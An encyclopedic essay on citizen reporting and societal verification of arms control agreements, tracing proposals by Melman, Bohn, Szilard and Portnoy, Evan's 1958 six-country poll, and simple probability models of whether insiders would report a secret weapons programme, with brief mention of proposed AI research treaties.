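# Citizen reporting and societal verification of arms control and AI agreements

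## What does it mean for a country's citizens to verify a treaty?

Societal verification is the idea that a country's own people can help an international body find out whether their government is keeping a treaty. It grew out of the debate on nuclear disarmament. A government that has promised to give up its bombs might hide a few that satellites and inspectors never find, but the people who built, moved and guarded them would know. If those people had a safe way to report the bombs, or a legal duty to, the government would risk being exposed however well it hid them. Since 2024, the idea has also appeared in proposals for treaties that would forbid some kinds of AI research, though no such treaty is in force.

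### How states check treaties, and what they miss

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to a treaty are keeping it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) treats these as separate tasks. Gathering evidence, which arms controllers call monitoring, is technical work with photographs, seismic readings, air samples and inspectors' notes. Judging the evidence is political, because someone has to decide what the treaty requires, how far to trust evidence that is rarely conclusive, and whether a breach was an oversight or a deliberate attempt to gain military advantage.

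Much of the evidence about whether states are complying with a treaty comes from an inspectorate, an international body set up to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does the same job for chemicals. States also use their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which diplomats call national technical means, to watch another country without entering it. The United States and Russia gained more than twenty years of practice inspecting each other's arsenals, but New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. Open Nuclear Network, a research group, describes verification regimes as "thinning".

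Both methods work better at some stages of a weapon's life than at others. In *Arms Control Procedure*, Barry Portnoy (1971) used the usual stages of research and development, testing, production and deployment, and pointed out that verifiers concentrate on testing and deployment. These are easier to observe because a nuclear test shakes the ground and a missile base is visible from orbit. A laboratory or workshop looks like any other building, and no conceivable number of inspectors could look inside every building that might house one. Even after deployment, a satellite photograph cannot show whether a missile carries one warhead or several.

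Weapons made before a treaty takes effect are harder still to account for. Seymour Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) reported on a large study at Columbia University of how inspectors might police a ban on major weapons. His colleagues went to a factory in the American Midwest and tried to work out its past output from the physical inputs it had used. An accurate estimate would have let inspectors check the stock of weapons a government declared. The likely error was too large for this, and Melman called the problem "substantially unsolved". Aerial photography was no better at finding finished missiles in camouflaged sites, a task one contributor compared to picking out manhole covers from 50,000 feet. Cameras have improved enormously since then, but they still can't photograph weapons stored under a roof.

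A small error matters more as the permitted number of weapons falls. The physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, thought that a verification system 90 to 95 per cent effective was generally good enough for non-nuclear weapons. Such a system would not be good enough in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, because a state that had kept even a few could blackmail the others.

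Weapons production can also be hidden by spreading it across many sites. Melman's main example was the Jewish underground army in Palestine under British rule, which made small arms, grenades and mortars in a network of workshops with anywhere from a handful of workers to more than a hundred. British soldiers and police searched roads, ports and, under curfew, private houses. By Melman's account, they found no more than one per cent of the weapons that the underground made or smuggled in. He relied on a paper by an officer, Gershon Rivlin, and on the testimony of people who had run the workshops, so the figure comes largely from the side that did the hiding. Public cooperation mattered more than search powers, and almost nobody in the population would talk to the British.

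Research is the hardest stage of a weapons program to detect. The microbiologist who advised Melman found that laboratories developing germ weapons use much the same equipment, methods and staff as laboratories doing ordinary medical work. Taking samples might not distinguish them either, because many dangerous strains grow only on a medium developed for them, and an inspector who does not know the medium may get a negative result and clear a guilty laboratory. Large-scale production is easier to detect because it requires special incinerators and safety equipment, but it starts only after the research is finished.

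In each of these gaps, someone knows what the instruments miss. *Psychological inspection* (1960), from the American defence research organisation RAND, proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places". Melman likewise argued that any sizeable secret programme needs many workers, and that one defector is enough to reveal it.

### Who reports, and to whom

Suppose a treaty forbids a country to make nuclear weapons, but its government sets up a small uranium enrichment plant in a warehouse outside a provincial town. A technician who assembles the machines writes to the inspectorate. This is whistleblowing, the disclosure of a violation by someone who works in the organisation or field concerned. The technician may know what the machines do, how many there are and who ordered them, but also has a great deal to lose, because so few people could have written the letter that the government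 could identify its author.

A farmer down the road, who has never been inside the site, notices guards, night deliveries and a new power line, and also writes to the inspectorate. Citizen reporting includes letters like this from members of the public who learn of a violation. The farmer is harder to identify than the technician and knows much less. Guards and night deliveries would be just as consistent with a legal business, such as a bonded whisky store.

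Open-source monitoring is outsiders' analysis of public data, such as satellite images, procurement records and social media. For example, an analyst abroad might compare commercial satellite photographs of a warehouse from last year and this year, find a purchase order for an unusual grade of steel, and post everything online. The analyst betrays no employer, and anyone can see the findings, including the offending government. A foreign intelligence service may have better satellite photographs of the same warehouse, but it answers to its own government, which may have reasons to keep quiet or to exaggerate.

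The two letters are valuable partly because they direct inspectors to particular places. Finding a small enrichment plant by sampling the environment across a whole country is very difficult, but the *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* points out that the odds improve greatly once the IAEA has some idea where to look. The report, by an international panel of nuclear experts, cites the scholar Ronald Mitchell, who likened routine IAEA inspection to a police patrol and reports from the public to a fire alarm. Routine inspections take place whether or not anything is wrong, while public reports depend on someone being close enough to notice a violation and willing to report it.

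These activities have two broader names with different meanings. "Inspection by the people" is Melman's 1958 term for a system in which citizens have a duty to report violations to the inspectorate, so it covers both the technician and the farmer. "Societal verification" is Rotblat's term for monitoring by the community at large, "by means other than technological verification", as a supplement to technical inspection. Rotblat considered citizen reporting its main form and gave scientists and engineers a special role as whistleblowers.

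NTI later adopted Rotblat's term but narrowed its meaning. Under its 2014 definition, states or international organisations use information that individuals and expert communities generate, without asking citizens to become "whistleblowers or amateur spies". This definition includes the foreign analyst but excludes the technician, and so leaves out the people who know most. The motive for the change is practical, because governments accept satellite pictures more easily than informers. Rotblat's wider sense is the useful one when the argument is about a duty to report.

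A duty to report legally requires people to tell the inspectorate about violations they know of. A protected right to report shields people who choose to speak but doesn't require anyone to do so. A technician who knew of a violation and said nothing would therefore break the law under a duty to report, but not if there were only a right.

### From Szilard to AI treaties

In March 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American bomb project, drafted a memorandum for President Roosevelt on how to prevent an arms race after the war. He wanted a future control system to be able to ask physicists and engineers everywhere for information, and saw that this meant guaranteeing their families' safety. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* quotes his warning that, after the First World War, German courts gave heavy sentences for espionage to some Germans who had told the Allied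 control commission about breaches of the disarmament terms. The Treaty of Versailles had not required Germany to repeal its espionage law.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) begins its history with Szilard's 1946 essay, "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?", which brought the case for inspection to the public. Detailed schemes came a decade later. Lewis Bohn, in a 1956 RAND memorandum, and Melman, in the Columbia study, independently proposed that ordinary people should report violations to an international authority. The proposals were timely because, as Bansak (2012) recounts, governments were debating a ban on nuclear tests, the United Nations put "general and complete disarmament" on its agenda in 1959, and nobody expected to take such promises on trust. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included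 a duty to report in their plan for a revised UN Charter, and Szilard returned to the subject in 1961 in *The Voice of the Dolphins*.

Interest in inspection by the people then collapsed. Portnoy found "no hint" of it in a 1968 book that tried to examine every verification procedure negotiators had discussed since 1945. Rotblat blamed the Cold War, which made general disarmament look hopeless. NTI points to satellites, which let governments look for themselves. Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian agree that satellites and spy planes played a part, and add American worries about spying. These accounts are broadly compatible. Governments had found a method they controlled, and had little reason to invest in one that depended on other countries' citizens or their own.

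Rotblat revived the proposal in a 1992 article, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The need for it had just become clear in Iraq, where the IAEA had failed before the 1991 Gulf War to detect years of secret nuclear work, most of it outside the scope of its normal inspections.

Technology, more than disarmament, drove the next revival. From about 2011, smartphones, social media and cheaper satellite images led arms control specialists to ask what the public was already recording unintentionally. Hinderstein and Hartigan (2012), of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described growing interest in using this large volume of open data to supplement national technical means. Attention shifted from insiders with secret knowledge to outsiders who could analyze public data. AI has begun to shift attention back to insiders. The agreements proposed since 2024 would forbid certain work, here called restricted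 research, and much of it consists of people writing and running software in ordinary offices, where a colleague may see more than any satellite could.

### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy's article appeared during the long period when the subject was neglected, and it remains a useful guide to what such a system needs. Portnoy set four conditions: enough people must be willing to report, they must have a secure channel to the authority, they must learn of violations and recognise them as violations, and the authority must be able to check their reports. Portnoy noted that the Norwegian scholar Johan Galtung had published a similar list in 1967.

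Portnoy expected people's willingness to report to be the hardest thing to secure. Rewards and asylum are easy to promise, but a hostile government can stop the money or close the border. Portnoy also had little confidence in a law requiring people to report. People whose government signs a treaty and then secretly breaks it face contradictory orders, and Portnoy thought most would do nothing. People in an open society can criticise the state and contact foreign bodies without serious reprisal, but those in a closed society cannot, and may judge reporting too dangerous even if they want to do it.

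The authority that receives citizens' reports has to be able to keep testing the channel they use to send them. Portnoy favoured the ordinary post, as Melman had. The authority could mail letters to itself from all over a country, and if some failed to arrive, that would itself be evidence of cheating.

How many citizens would know about a violation depends heavily on what the treaty forbids. Portnoy considered an agreement that froze each superpower at something over 1,000 missile launchers on land and 500 at sea. A government would have to build so many more launchers to upset that balance that thousands of its citizens would know about the scheme. Under a ban on all nuclear weapons, by contrast, a small group of scientists and politicians might secretly assemble three or four warheads that fit into suitcases. Even people who work on a weapon may not recognize it. The relatively simple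 V-2 rocket had over 80,000 parts, and someone machining one of them may have no idea what it is for. Secretive states also divide up knowledge on purpose. Portnoy, following Melman, proposed that the authority publish the telltale signs in technical journals, so that a machinist asked for a certain precision or alloy would know what it might mean.

Citizens' reports need to be checked because they can do harm. Well-meaning people make mistakes, and a government planning to cheat could flood the authority with false alarms to slow it down. A steady stream of unclear accusations might set off repeated crises until the parties gave up on the treaty.

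A scheme needs to meet all four conditions, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. Publishing the signs of a violation helps people recognise one, and will also bring in more mistaken reports. Anonymity makes people more willing to report, but NTI warns that it is not always compatible with validation, since an inspector may need to ask the person how they know. Opinion polls, the fate of people who have exposed secret weapons work, the record of satellite analysts and the way AI laboratories are organised each provide evidence on one or more of Portnoy's conditions. The case for a duty to report depends on this evidence.

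## What did Melman and his contemporaries propose?

In January 1957, Melman and his contributors to the Columbia study began studying whether factory inspectors could stop a country from secretly building long-range missiles. They went through the missile more or less part by part. Inspectors could not control some of the parts, so Melman turned to the workforce.

### What inspectors could check

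Melman assumed that the major governments had already agreed to stop making all important weapons, and that each would keep the agreement if it could satisfy itself that the others were doing so. He chose this extreme case as the hardest test of an inspection system. He used the United States as the territory to be inspected, partly so that Americans could judge a system they would have to live under before proposing it to everyone else. His contributors used only published information. He thought this made their conclusions cautious, since secret documents might have revealed more places to check, but he admitted that the documents might also have revealed ways to bypass the places already listed.

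The imaginary violator could be a government or a group of senior officers who believed that the politicians had left the country open to attack. It needed 200 to 400 large missiles and had about two years to build them. Melman estimated that this many could wreck the main cities and industries of any of the larger countries, even if half failed or were shot down. He considered a system "workable" if it made cheating extremely difficult, even if it would not always catch the violator.

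Some of the results were encouraging. The physicist Jay Orear calculated that monitoring stations within 300 miles of a blast would detect any nuclear test much larger than the biggest conventional bombs of the Second World War. Melman estimated the American share of the network at 15 stations and 225 staff. Radar at the same stations could detect tests of high-altitude missiles. Inspectors could also monitor the production of missile gyroscopes, which needed parts accurate to millionths of an inch that few factories had the machines to make.

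Other parts of the missile gave inspectors almost nothing to look for. A competent engineer could build the guidance electronics from components sold in a good radio shop, and the fuel could be petrol or alcohol burned with liquid oxygen. Auditing the government's accounts would not help much more. Jesse Burkhead, who studied budgets for the project, thought American officials could easily hide items of up to $100 million, and larger ones with more difficulty. The missiles would cost $400 million to $800 million over the two years, so a finance ministry would have to split the cost among a small number of items to hide it easily.

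Melman's estimates of field staff for the United States total between 15,000 and 31,000 people, excluding administrators and staff for the laboratories and metalworking plants that inspectors would only sample. Even this many inspectors could not confirm how many weapons the country had when the treaty began. Armies number their expensive equipment and keep careful records of it, but a government can forge records. Measuring nuclear material could not confirm the number either, because chemical plants could account for the uranium passing through them only to within a few per cent, and a few per cent of many years' production is enough for a dangerous number of bombs. Melman conceded that the first agreements might have to control new production while letting governments keep and register their existing stocks.

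### Three teams try to cheat

To test the system, Melman organised three "evasion teams" and asked each to plan how to evade it. The teams had the same instructions, worked separately and drew on different mixes of occupations. None included soldiers or officials. Team A worked on secret production, Team B on preparations made before the inspectors arrived, and Team C on cheating by a second-rank power.

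The teams found that building complicated weapons in secret would be very hard, even with ingenious methods. Hiding weapons while disarmament was still being phased in was much more promising, and Team B and Melman both thought it the most likely way to succeed. Team B suggested fixing missiles under water, an idea that may have seemed fanciful until the *New York Times* reported in April 1958 that the US Navy had fired missiles from below the surface. The team also thought that as few as six men could operate some very destructive weapons.

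Melman expected these reports to dismay his readers, and he added that full-time military planners had probably thought of worse. He argued that the six men could not run a military campaign by themselves. They would need help from at least part of the population, and people would give it only if they shared what he called an "evasion mentality", the belief that their country has to cheat and that making weapons of mass destruction is reasonable. This is a good answer to a plan of conquest but a weaker one to blackmail, for which six men and a believable threat might be enough.

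### Counting the workers

Melman based his case for relying on people on the amount of labour a violator would need to build missiles. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make in quantity, and he valued an hour of labour, with overheads, at about $5. Each missile would therefore take 400,000 hours of work, or 200 man-years at 2,000 hours a year. The violator's 200 to 400 missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years.

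A man-year is an amount of work, so the number of workers depends on the schedule. Spread over the violator's two years, the work would occupy 20,000 to 40,000 people full time. This figure omits some workers, because the $2 million leaves out research, new factories and the warhead. It also includes people who would never know they had contributed to a missile, such as miners and power-station workers, because a missile's price includes the labour that went into its steel, components and electricity. For a scheme that depends on informers, this overcount matters more than the omission.

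Even so, a secret missile programme would involve a very large number of people in a wide range of trades. A large missile had 20,000 to 30,000 parts, which someone had to make, test, pack, move and store. The violator would have to hide all of this from an inspectorate that needed to discover only a few pieces of it.

### Melman's design

Melman wanted the treaty to spell out the citizens' duty to report. He left the details of courts and punishments to lawyers, but he thought a legal system outside the national ones might have to deal with violations, since a government that was secretly building missiles could hardly be trusted to prosecute the people helping it.

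People would also have to hear about the duty from someone other than their own government. The treaty would guarantee the inspectorate a minimum amount of radio and television time and newspaper space in each country, and its staff could take part in the work of local universities. They would mainly argue that the agreement protected everyone from mutual extermination and that breaking it was a crime against humanity. Melman hoped that people who accepted this would be hard to recruit for a secret arms programme, which goes further than expecting them to write letters about one.

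The inspectorate would use the same outlets to publish the telltale signs of a violation. Melman wanted the public to look out for special machines, unusually precise or heat-resistant parts, certain kinds of accident, military work in college workshops, and weapons laboratories disguised as ordinary ones. Workers needed such a list even in an open economy, because ordinary firms often kept them from knowing what a part was for, and the wartime atomic bomb project had done so on a huge scale. Melman also suggested that each government give the inspectorate a list of every site where it kept the work confidential, for whatever reason.

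Melman proposed that citizens mail their reports to a well-known address in the capital, and that the inspectorate send its own letters and parcels to check for tampering. This check works only if censors cannot tell test letters from real ones and inspectors can tell whether an envelope has been opened, so he recommended studying the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives. The check does less to protect the writers, because police could leave the mail alone and still watch the postbox outside a missile plant.

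The inspectorate was to automatically protect anyone who reported, which might mean guarding them where they lived for a time or helping them move to another country. Finally, the inspectorate needed an unrestricted right to enter places and question people, because without it inspectors could not check the suspicions raised by a letter.

Melman had some reason to think people would cooperate, including a six-country poll he commissioned from the sociologist William Evan, but he doubted the scheme would be of much use in the Soviet Union as it was then.

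### Laws, rewards and radio sets

In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, the physicist Bernard Feld credited Lewis Bohn with the first systematic study of inspection that relies on people. According to RAND's summary, Bohn's "psychological inspection" was attractive because it could apply to so many of the activities a treaty might limit. A person who knows about a violation can report it whether it involves bombs, germs or troop numbers, whereas a seismograph is useful only for detecting explosions.

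Bohn was stricter than Melman about the law. In a passage that Rotblat quotes, he proposed that every government joining the treaty should have to make it a crime under its own law to break the agreement or to hide knowledge of a violation from the inspectorate. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation. While a government is cheating, its prosecutors are unlikely to charge anyone with keeping its secrets, so the threat of punishment is effective only if the violation later comes out. The publicity requirement is cleverer because the inspectorate could notice a failure to comply at once by reading the newspapers, and could treat that obstruction as evidence, as with Melman's test letters.

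The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, also writing in Daedalus, gave a further reason for making leaders urge the public to help inspectors. Repeated appeals would make a secret programme harder to staff, because some of the officials and technicians it needed would take the appeals seriously. Pool thought the main purpose of such propaganda was to commit the governments that issued it, rather than to persuade the public.

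Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote the duty to report into a draft treaty, parts of which Rotblat also reprints. Anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a United Nations inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalise a person or organisation for supplying information, directly or indirectly. The reprinted clauses set no punishment for staying silent, whereas Bohn would have used the criminal law to push people to report.

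Leo Szilard proposed the largest reward in *On Disarmament* (Szilard, 1961), a paper for the Pugwash conferences of scientists. He imagined the American president explaining on television that the country wanted to keep the treaty, that any hidden bombs were the work of over-zealous subordinates who did not understand the national interest, and that finding them was a patriotic duty. Whoever exposed a major violation would receive $1 million, free of tax, and could take it abroad and live in luxury. At the $5 an hour in Melman's calculation, one missile worker would need a century to earn that much. The speech was as important as the money, since it would let people inform on a government agency without feeling that they were betraying the government.

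In this version, the president's contingency fund paid the reward. Rotblat describes another version, from *The Voice of the Dolphins*, in which the accused government paid and could recover the money if the information proved false. A refundable reward gives people less reason to invent violations, although the government might have difficulty recovering $1 million from a family that has already moved abroad.

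The plans also differed over how a report should reach the inspectorate. Portnoy collected the main suggestions:

- Bohn wanted telephone offices throughout each country, so that people could call anonymously even if the government was tapping private lines.
- Szilard wanted offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum.
- Galtung asked his fellow scientists to design a free transistor radio, able to send as well as receive, for every household, tuned to the inspectorate's wavelength.

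Each of these proposals dealt with a different danger. Bohn's offices hid the caller's name, Szilard's plan took the whole family out of reach, and Galtung's radios removed the need to travel to an office that the police might be watching. But police can watch a telephone office as easily as a postbox, and anyone with direction-finding equipment can locate a transmitter. Portnoy himself objected that all these channels intruded on a country's sovereignty more than they needed to, and probably more than governments would accept, when the post already existed and was easy to test.

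Some writers did not want to wait for volunteers. Portnoy mentions a proposal to question prominent scientists and engineers at regular intervals. Feld suggested keeping a census of specialists to show when a large number had vanished from ordinary work, but noted that it would miss people who went straight from university into a secret laboratory. He also listed lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis as subjects for study, while warning that constitutions and civilised conduct limit their use. Routine questioning has one advantage over a postbox, which is that if every senior engineer is interviewed each year, attending an interview does not mark anybody out as an informer.

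Galtung (1967), in *Two Approaches To Disarmament*, tried to explain why diplomats took up none of these proposals. He argued that negotiators modelled disarmament on domestic law, with rules, detectives, judges and punishments. In his view, distrustful people who think this way will always find another loophole in the controls, and they overlook whatever does not fit the model, including citizens' inspection of their own government. His criticism applies only partly to Melman, Bohn, and Clark and Sohn, who all wanted citizens to do the inspecting but each began by writing a legal duty.

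### How likely is a report?

All these plans assume that if enough people know a secret, one of them will tell. A simple formula shows how far the numbers support this. Suppose that n people know about a violation and that each of them reports it with probability p. One person stays silent with probability 1 − p. If everyone decides independently, the probability that all n stay silent is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is whatever is left:

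1 − (1 − p)^n

Now suppose that people are so reluctant that only one in 10,000 would report (p = 0.0001). If 40,000 people know, which is the full-time workforce for 400 missiles in two years, the chance of at least one report is about 98 per cent. With 20,000 people it is 86 per cent, and with 50 it is about 0.5 per cent. The chance falls because the expected number of reports, n times p, drops from four in the first case to 0.005 in the last.

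So the inspectorate does not need most people to be brave if enough of them know the secret. But n should include only the people who understand what they are looking at, not everyone on the payroll. If only one worker in ten realises that the parts are for missiles, n falls from 40,000 to 4,000 and the chance of a report falls to about 33 per cent. Publishing the signs of a violation, which was part of Melman's plan, might therefore matter as much as persuading people to risk reporting one.

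The same formula applies to the test letters. If a government secretly stops one letter in 20 at random, and the inspectorate posts 100 test letters, the chance that at least one goes missing is over 99 per cent. A government could try to avoid detection by stopping the mail from only one town, so the test letters had to come from all over the country.

Independence is a much safer assumption for letters than for people. Workers in a secret plant have the same employer, hear the same news and fear the same police. The government may have picked them for their loyalty. If they come to think the treaty is a trap for their country, most of them will do so at the same time. If they believe the police read the inspectorate's mail, they will all stop writing at once.

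Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the whole workforce is loyal or terrified, in which case nobody reports, and an even chance that each worker reports with probability 0.0002. The average is still one in 10,000, but with 40,000 workers the chance of a report is now about 50 per cent instead of 98. Adding another million workers would not raise it above 50 per cent, because in half of the cases no one will talk. The Jewish underground in Palestine was close to this kind of case. Imitation does not solve the problem, because one person's example may encourage others only after that person has come forward.

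None of these writers knew what p was, but Szilard proposed a way to measure something like it. He worried that citizens would stop looking if there were no bombs to find, so he suggested that the government hide some as a "game". Committees of three to seven people would each hide a bomb or rocket. They could lie, cheat and threaten to keep it hidden, and would receive a bonus equal to their salary for each year they succeeded. The government would give an international commission a sealed, numbered envelope describing each hiding place, along with envelopes of blank paper so that nobody could learn the number of bombs by counting envelopes.

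Citizens who found a bomb would report it for a reward, and the government would have to name the matching envelope or the bomb would be considered illegal. From time to time, foreign governments could open perhaps 50 envelopes at random to see how many of the planted bombs were still hidden. Szilard argued that if few stayed hidden for more than a year or two, no agency would dare to hide real bombs, because it could hide them no better than the planted ones.

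This last step is doubtful. A government could save its best hiding places and its most loyal people for the real bombs, and use the game to learn which tricks fail. Still, such a game would have produced data on whether the public actually notices and reports hidden weapons, which no opinion poll can provide. It would have revealed less about insiders, since each committee had so few of them.

Portnoy's objection that a small cabal could build a few suitcase bombs also rests on small numbers, and the formula suggests that citizen reporting would be unlikely to expose such a group. For 50 people to produce the same 98 per cent chance of a report as 40,000, each would need about an 8 per cent probability of reporting, nearly 800 times higher than in the example. The cabal would also choose its own members, and would probably avoid the people most likely to write to the inspectorate.

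The objection exposes a mismatch in Melman's argument. His calculation is about building hundreds of new missiles, which his evasion teams already considered very difficult to do in secret. They thought hiding old weapons was the method most likely to work. Melman said this would also take many people, but he gave no figure. Thousands of workers may have built the weapons years before, without any of them knowing the total or where the last few went. In Daedalus, Feld asked whether a hidden stockpile needs maintenance that someone might notice. He thought answering this would require highly classified information.

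Szilard responded that a few hidden bombs would matter less than people feared. He believed that a country might hide the bombs but could not keep a whole system for delivering them in working order under reasonable inspection. Because an ordinary airliner could carry a bomb across an ocean, he proposed putting a team of perhaps three inspectors on every flight. Inspectors on flights would not cover ships, trucks or Portnoy's suitcases.

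Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. The consequences he considered ranged from world disapproval to military measures by the injured country. In the same terms as the formula, if P is the chance of exposure, G the gain from cheating undetected and L the loss from being caught, a government can expect to lose by cheating when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × G. When P is 98 per cent, a loss of more than one forty-ninth of the gain is enough to deter. When P is 0.5 per cent, as it was for the group of 50, the loss has to be more than 199 times the gain.

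## Would people report, and does a legal duty make it likelier?

The calculations for citizen reporting depend on p, the probability that someone who knows about a violation will report it. Melman's only evidence about p was a poll that William Evan designed for the Columbia study. Evan could only ask people what they would do, because the treaty did not exist. Researchers have since studied how people respond to real or staged wrongdoing, and whether duties, money and protection change what they do. Most of this work examines company fraud or child abuse, or consists of laboratory experiments, so it applies to weapons only by analogy.

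### Evan's poll of March 1958

Interviewers questioned 3,629 people in six countries. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates covered the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and India between 7 and 13 March. The newspaper *Yomiuri* covered Japan and finished on 29 March. The interviewers asked three main questions:

- Would you favour a worldwide organisation that carried out regular inspections to make sure no country was making nuclear bombs or missiles?
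- If it existed, would you favour making it everyone's duty to report secret attempts to make them?
- If you knew that someone in your country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would you tell the organisation's local office?

| Country | People asked | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
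| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

Evan had expected support to fall with each question. Approving of inspection commits people to nothing, but a duty to report might mean giving evidence against a friend or the government, and the last question asked people whether they would personally report. Support fell at each step in Britain, France, West Germany and India. In Japan it rose slightly on the last question, by the equivalent of six people.

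In the United States the pattern was reversed, with 70 per cent favouring inspection, 73 per cent favouring a legal duty to report and 80 per cent willing to report. The comments interviewers recorded suggest why. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while those who would report talked about obeying the law. One said, "If it's a law, it's a citizen's duty to report." At least 7 per cent of the American sample must have been willing to report without favouring the duty. This is the poll's best hint that a law might lead people who dislike it to report anyway, although respondents elsewhere mentioned the law much less often.

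Evan suspected that the questions measured whether people put mankind above the nation, so he put them to two New York groups that he expected to disagree. The Federation of American Scientists had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons for more than ten years. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, stood for patriotism and military strength. Of the 32 Federation members he asked, 97 per cent favoured inspection, 78 per cent favoured the legal duty to report and 84 per cent said they would report. Among 76 Legion members, the figures were 53, 59 and 59 per cent.

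The groups differed as Evan had predicted, but nearly six in ten Legionnaires still said they would report to an international office. He concluded that many people faced with an unfamiliar proposal fell back on familiar ideas, such as wanting peace or doing one's legal duty. This is encouraging for treaty designers, because a habit of obeying the law may be enough for some people to report, even without the loyalty to mankind that Rotblat later hoped people would develop.

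Scientists and engineers interested Evan most because they could recognise secret weapons work as well as see it. In the six national samples, 84 per cent of them said they would report it, against 69 per cent of everyone else, but only 51 scientists and engineers took part. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this wide, but Evan pooled six countries whose results differed a lot. If most of the 51 were American, the fair comparison would be with the 80 per cent of all Americans who said they would report, and the gap would almost disappear. Rotblat called the difference significant and made scientists the key group for citizen reporting. There are other good reasons to focus on scientists, such as what they know, but a sample of 51 is weak evidence that they are more willing to report.

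Factory workers' answers matter at least as much for Melman's argument, which relied on tens of thousands of them making missile parts. In the United States, 78 per cent of manual workers said they would report, compared with 83 per cent of non-manual workers; in Britain, 47 and 54 per cent did. Manual workers were more willing than others in France and in Japan, where 92 per cent of them said they would report. But the Japanese sample included only 47 manual workers, and more than half were fishermen, whom Evan thought especially aware of radioactive fallout. Four years earlier, an American nuclear test had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

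In all six countries, the more people worried about nuclear war, the more willing they were to report. Evan inferred that support would grow if the fear of war grew. Support may also shrink as that fear fades. If a treaty succeeded and people felt safe for twenty years, fewer of them might be worried enough to report a government that broke it.

### How far to trust the answers

Portnoy thought the question about reporting was badly designed. It asked about "someone" secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, and he pointed out that nobody knows how many respondents thought this included their own government or a person acting on its orders. An American in 1958 could easily have pictured a foreign agent or a criminal gang. A person willing to help the police by reporting a gang might not be willing to report the Air Force. Szilard's imagined presidential speech, which blamed hidden bombs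 on over-zealous subordinates, would have made reporting the Air Force seem more like reporting a gang.

The samples had problems too, most of which Evan admitted. The Indian interviewers worked in only two states and Delhi, which together held about a quarter of the population. They drew names from electoral registers that listed few women, and ended up with 61 women and 189 men. This matters because 69 per cent of the Indian men would report, but only 44 per cent of the women would. The Japanese sample had too few older people, manual workers and rural residents, and 43 per cent of its members had been to college. Even with perfect sampling, Japan's 83 per cent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five points with a group of 200.

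Later writers made the poll sound stronger than it was. Rotblat wrote that the samples matched the populations by sex and age, and that men and women answered alike. Neither is true of India. Portnoy wrote that a large majority in every country was willing to take part, but in Britain 50 per cent were. Britain is an important exception because it was one of the two countries in the poll that then had nuclear weapons. Evan suggested that having these weapons made people feel safer and less interested in disarmament. If so, willingness to report may be lowest in the countries with the most to hide, although the American figures are evidence against this.

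Evan could not poll the Soviet Union or its allies, and Melman doubted that the answers would have meant much. Such a poll depends on people seeing politics as their business and being able to criticise the government without serious reprisal. Portnoy saw no reason to think Soviet scientists would be less willing to report than Western ones, but he had no data either. In 1993 Rotblat suggested repeating the survey in the former Soviet countries and in states that wanted nuclear weapons.

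Johan Galtung ran a similar survey in Norway in 1964. Portnoy reports, without giving figures, that an overwhelming percentage of Norwegians favoured inspection by the people and were willing to cooperate personally. This makes it less likely that Evan's findings were an accident of one month in 1958. But Norway was also an open society, and it was small and had no nuclear weapons, so the survey adds no evidence about the hardest cases.

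### What people say and what they do

Melman knew that some people who promised to report would not do so, but he argued that if even half of them did, that would still be massive support against secret rearmament. Half of the American 80 per cent is 40 per cent. If ten people shared a secret and each independently had a 40 per cent chance of reporting it (p = 0.4), the chance that at least one would report it would be over 99 per cent. Yet governments have kept secrets among thousands of people for years. No treaty obliged those people to talk, but halving the figure still looks like much too small a discount.

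Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested whether people report wrongdoing as often as they predict in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), an experiment at a Dutch university. A researcher told students about a planned study of sensory deprivation, which had badly frightened earlier volunteers, and asked them to write an enthusiastic statement to recruit their friends. The students could report the study to a research committee by putting a form in a box. Of 149 students, about 77 per cent wrote the statement, 14 per cent refused without reporting anything, and 9 per cent reported the researcher. When the psychologists described the same situation to 138 other students, about 65 per cent predicted they would report it, and fewer than 4 per cent thought they would write the statement.

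So only about one in seven of those who might have promised to report actually did. If the same ratio held for the Americans in Evan's poll, p would be about 11 per cent, which would still be enough to expose a group of 50. But the Dutch students risked an awkward conversation with a stranger, while a missile worker might risk prison. The students also had no training in secrecy, no colleagues to betray and no reason to believe that the study protected their country. The figure for weapons work is probably far lower than 11 per cent, but we can't estimate how much lower from the poll or the experiment.

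People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to who will report. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had done so. Surveys of intentions could therefore mislead an inspectorate about which professions or factories it can rely on.

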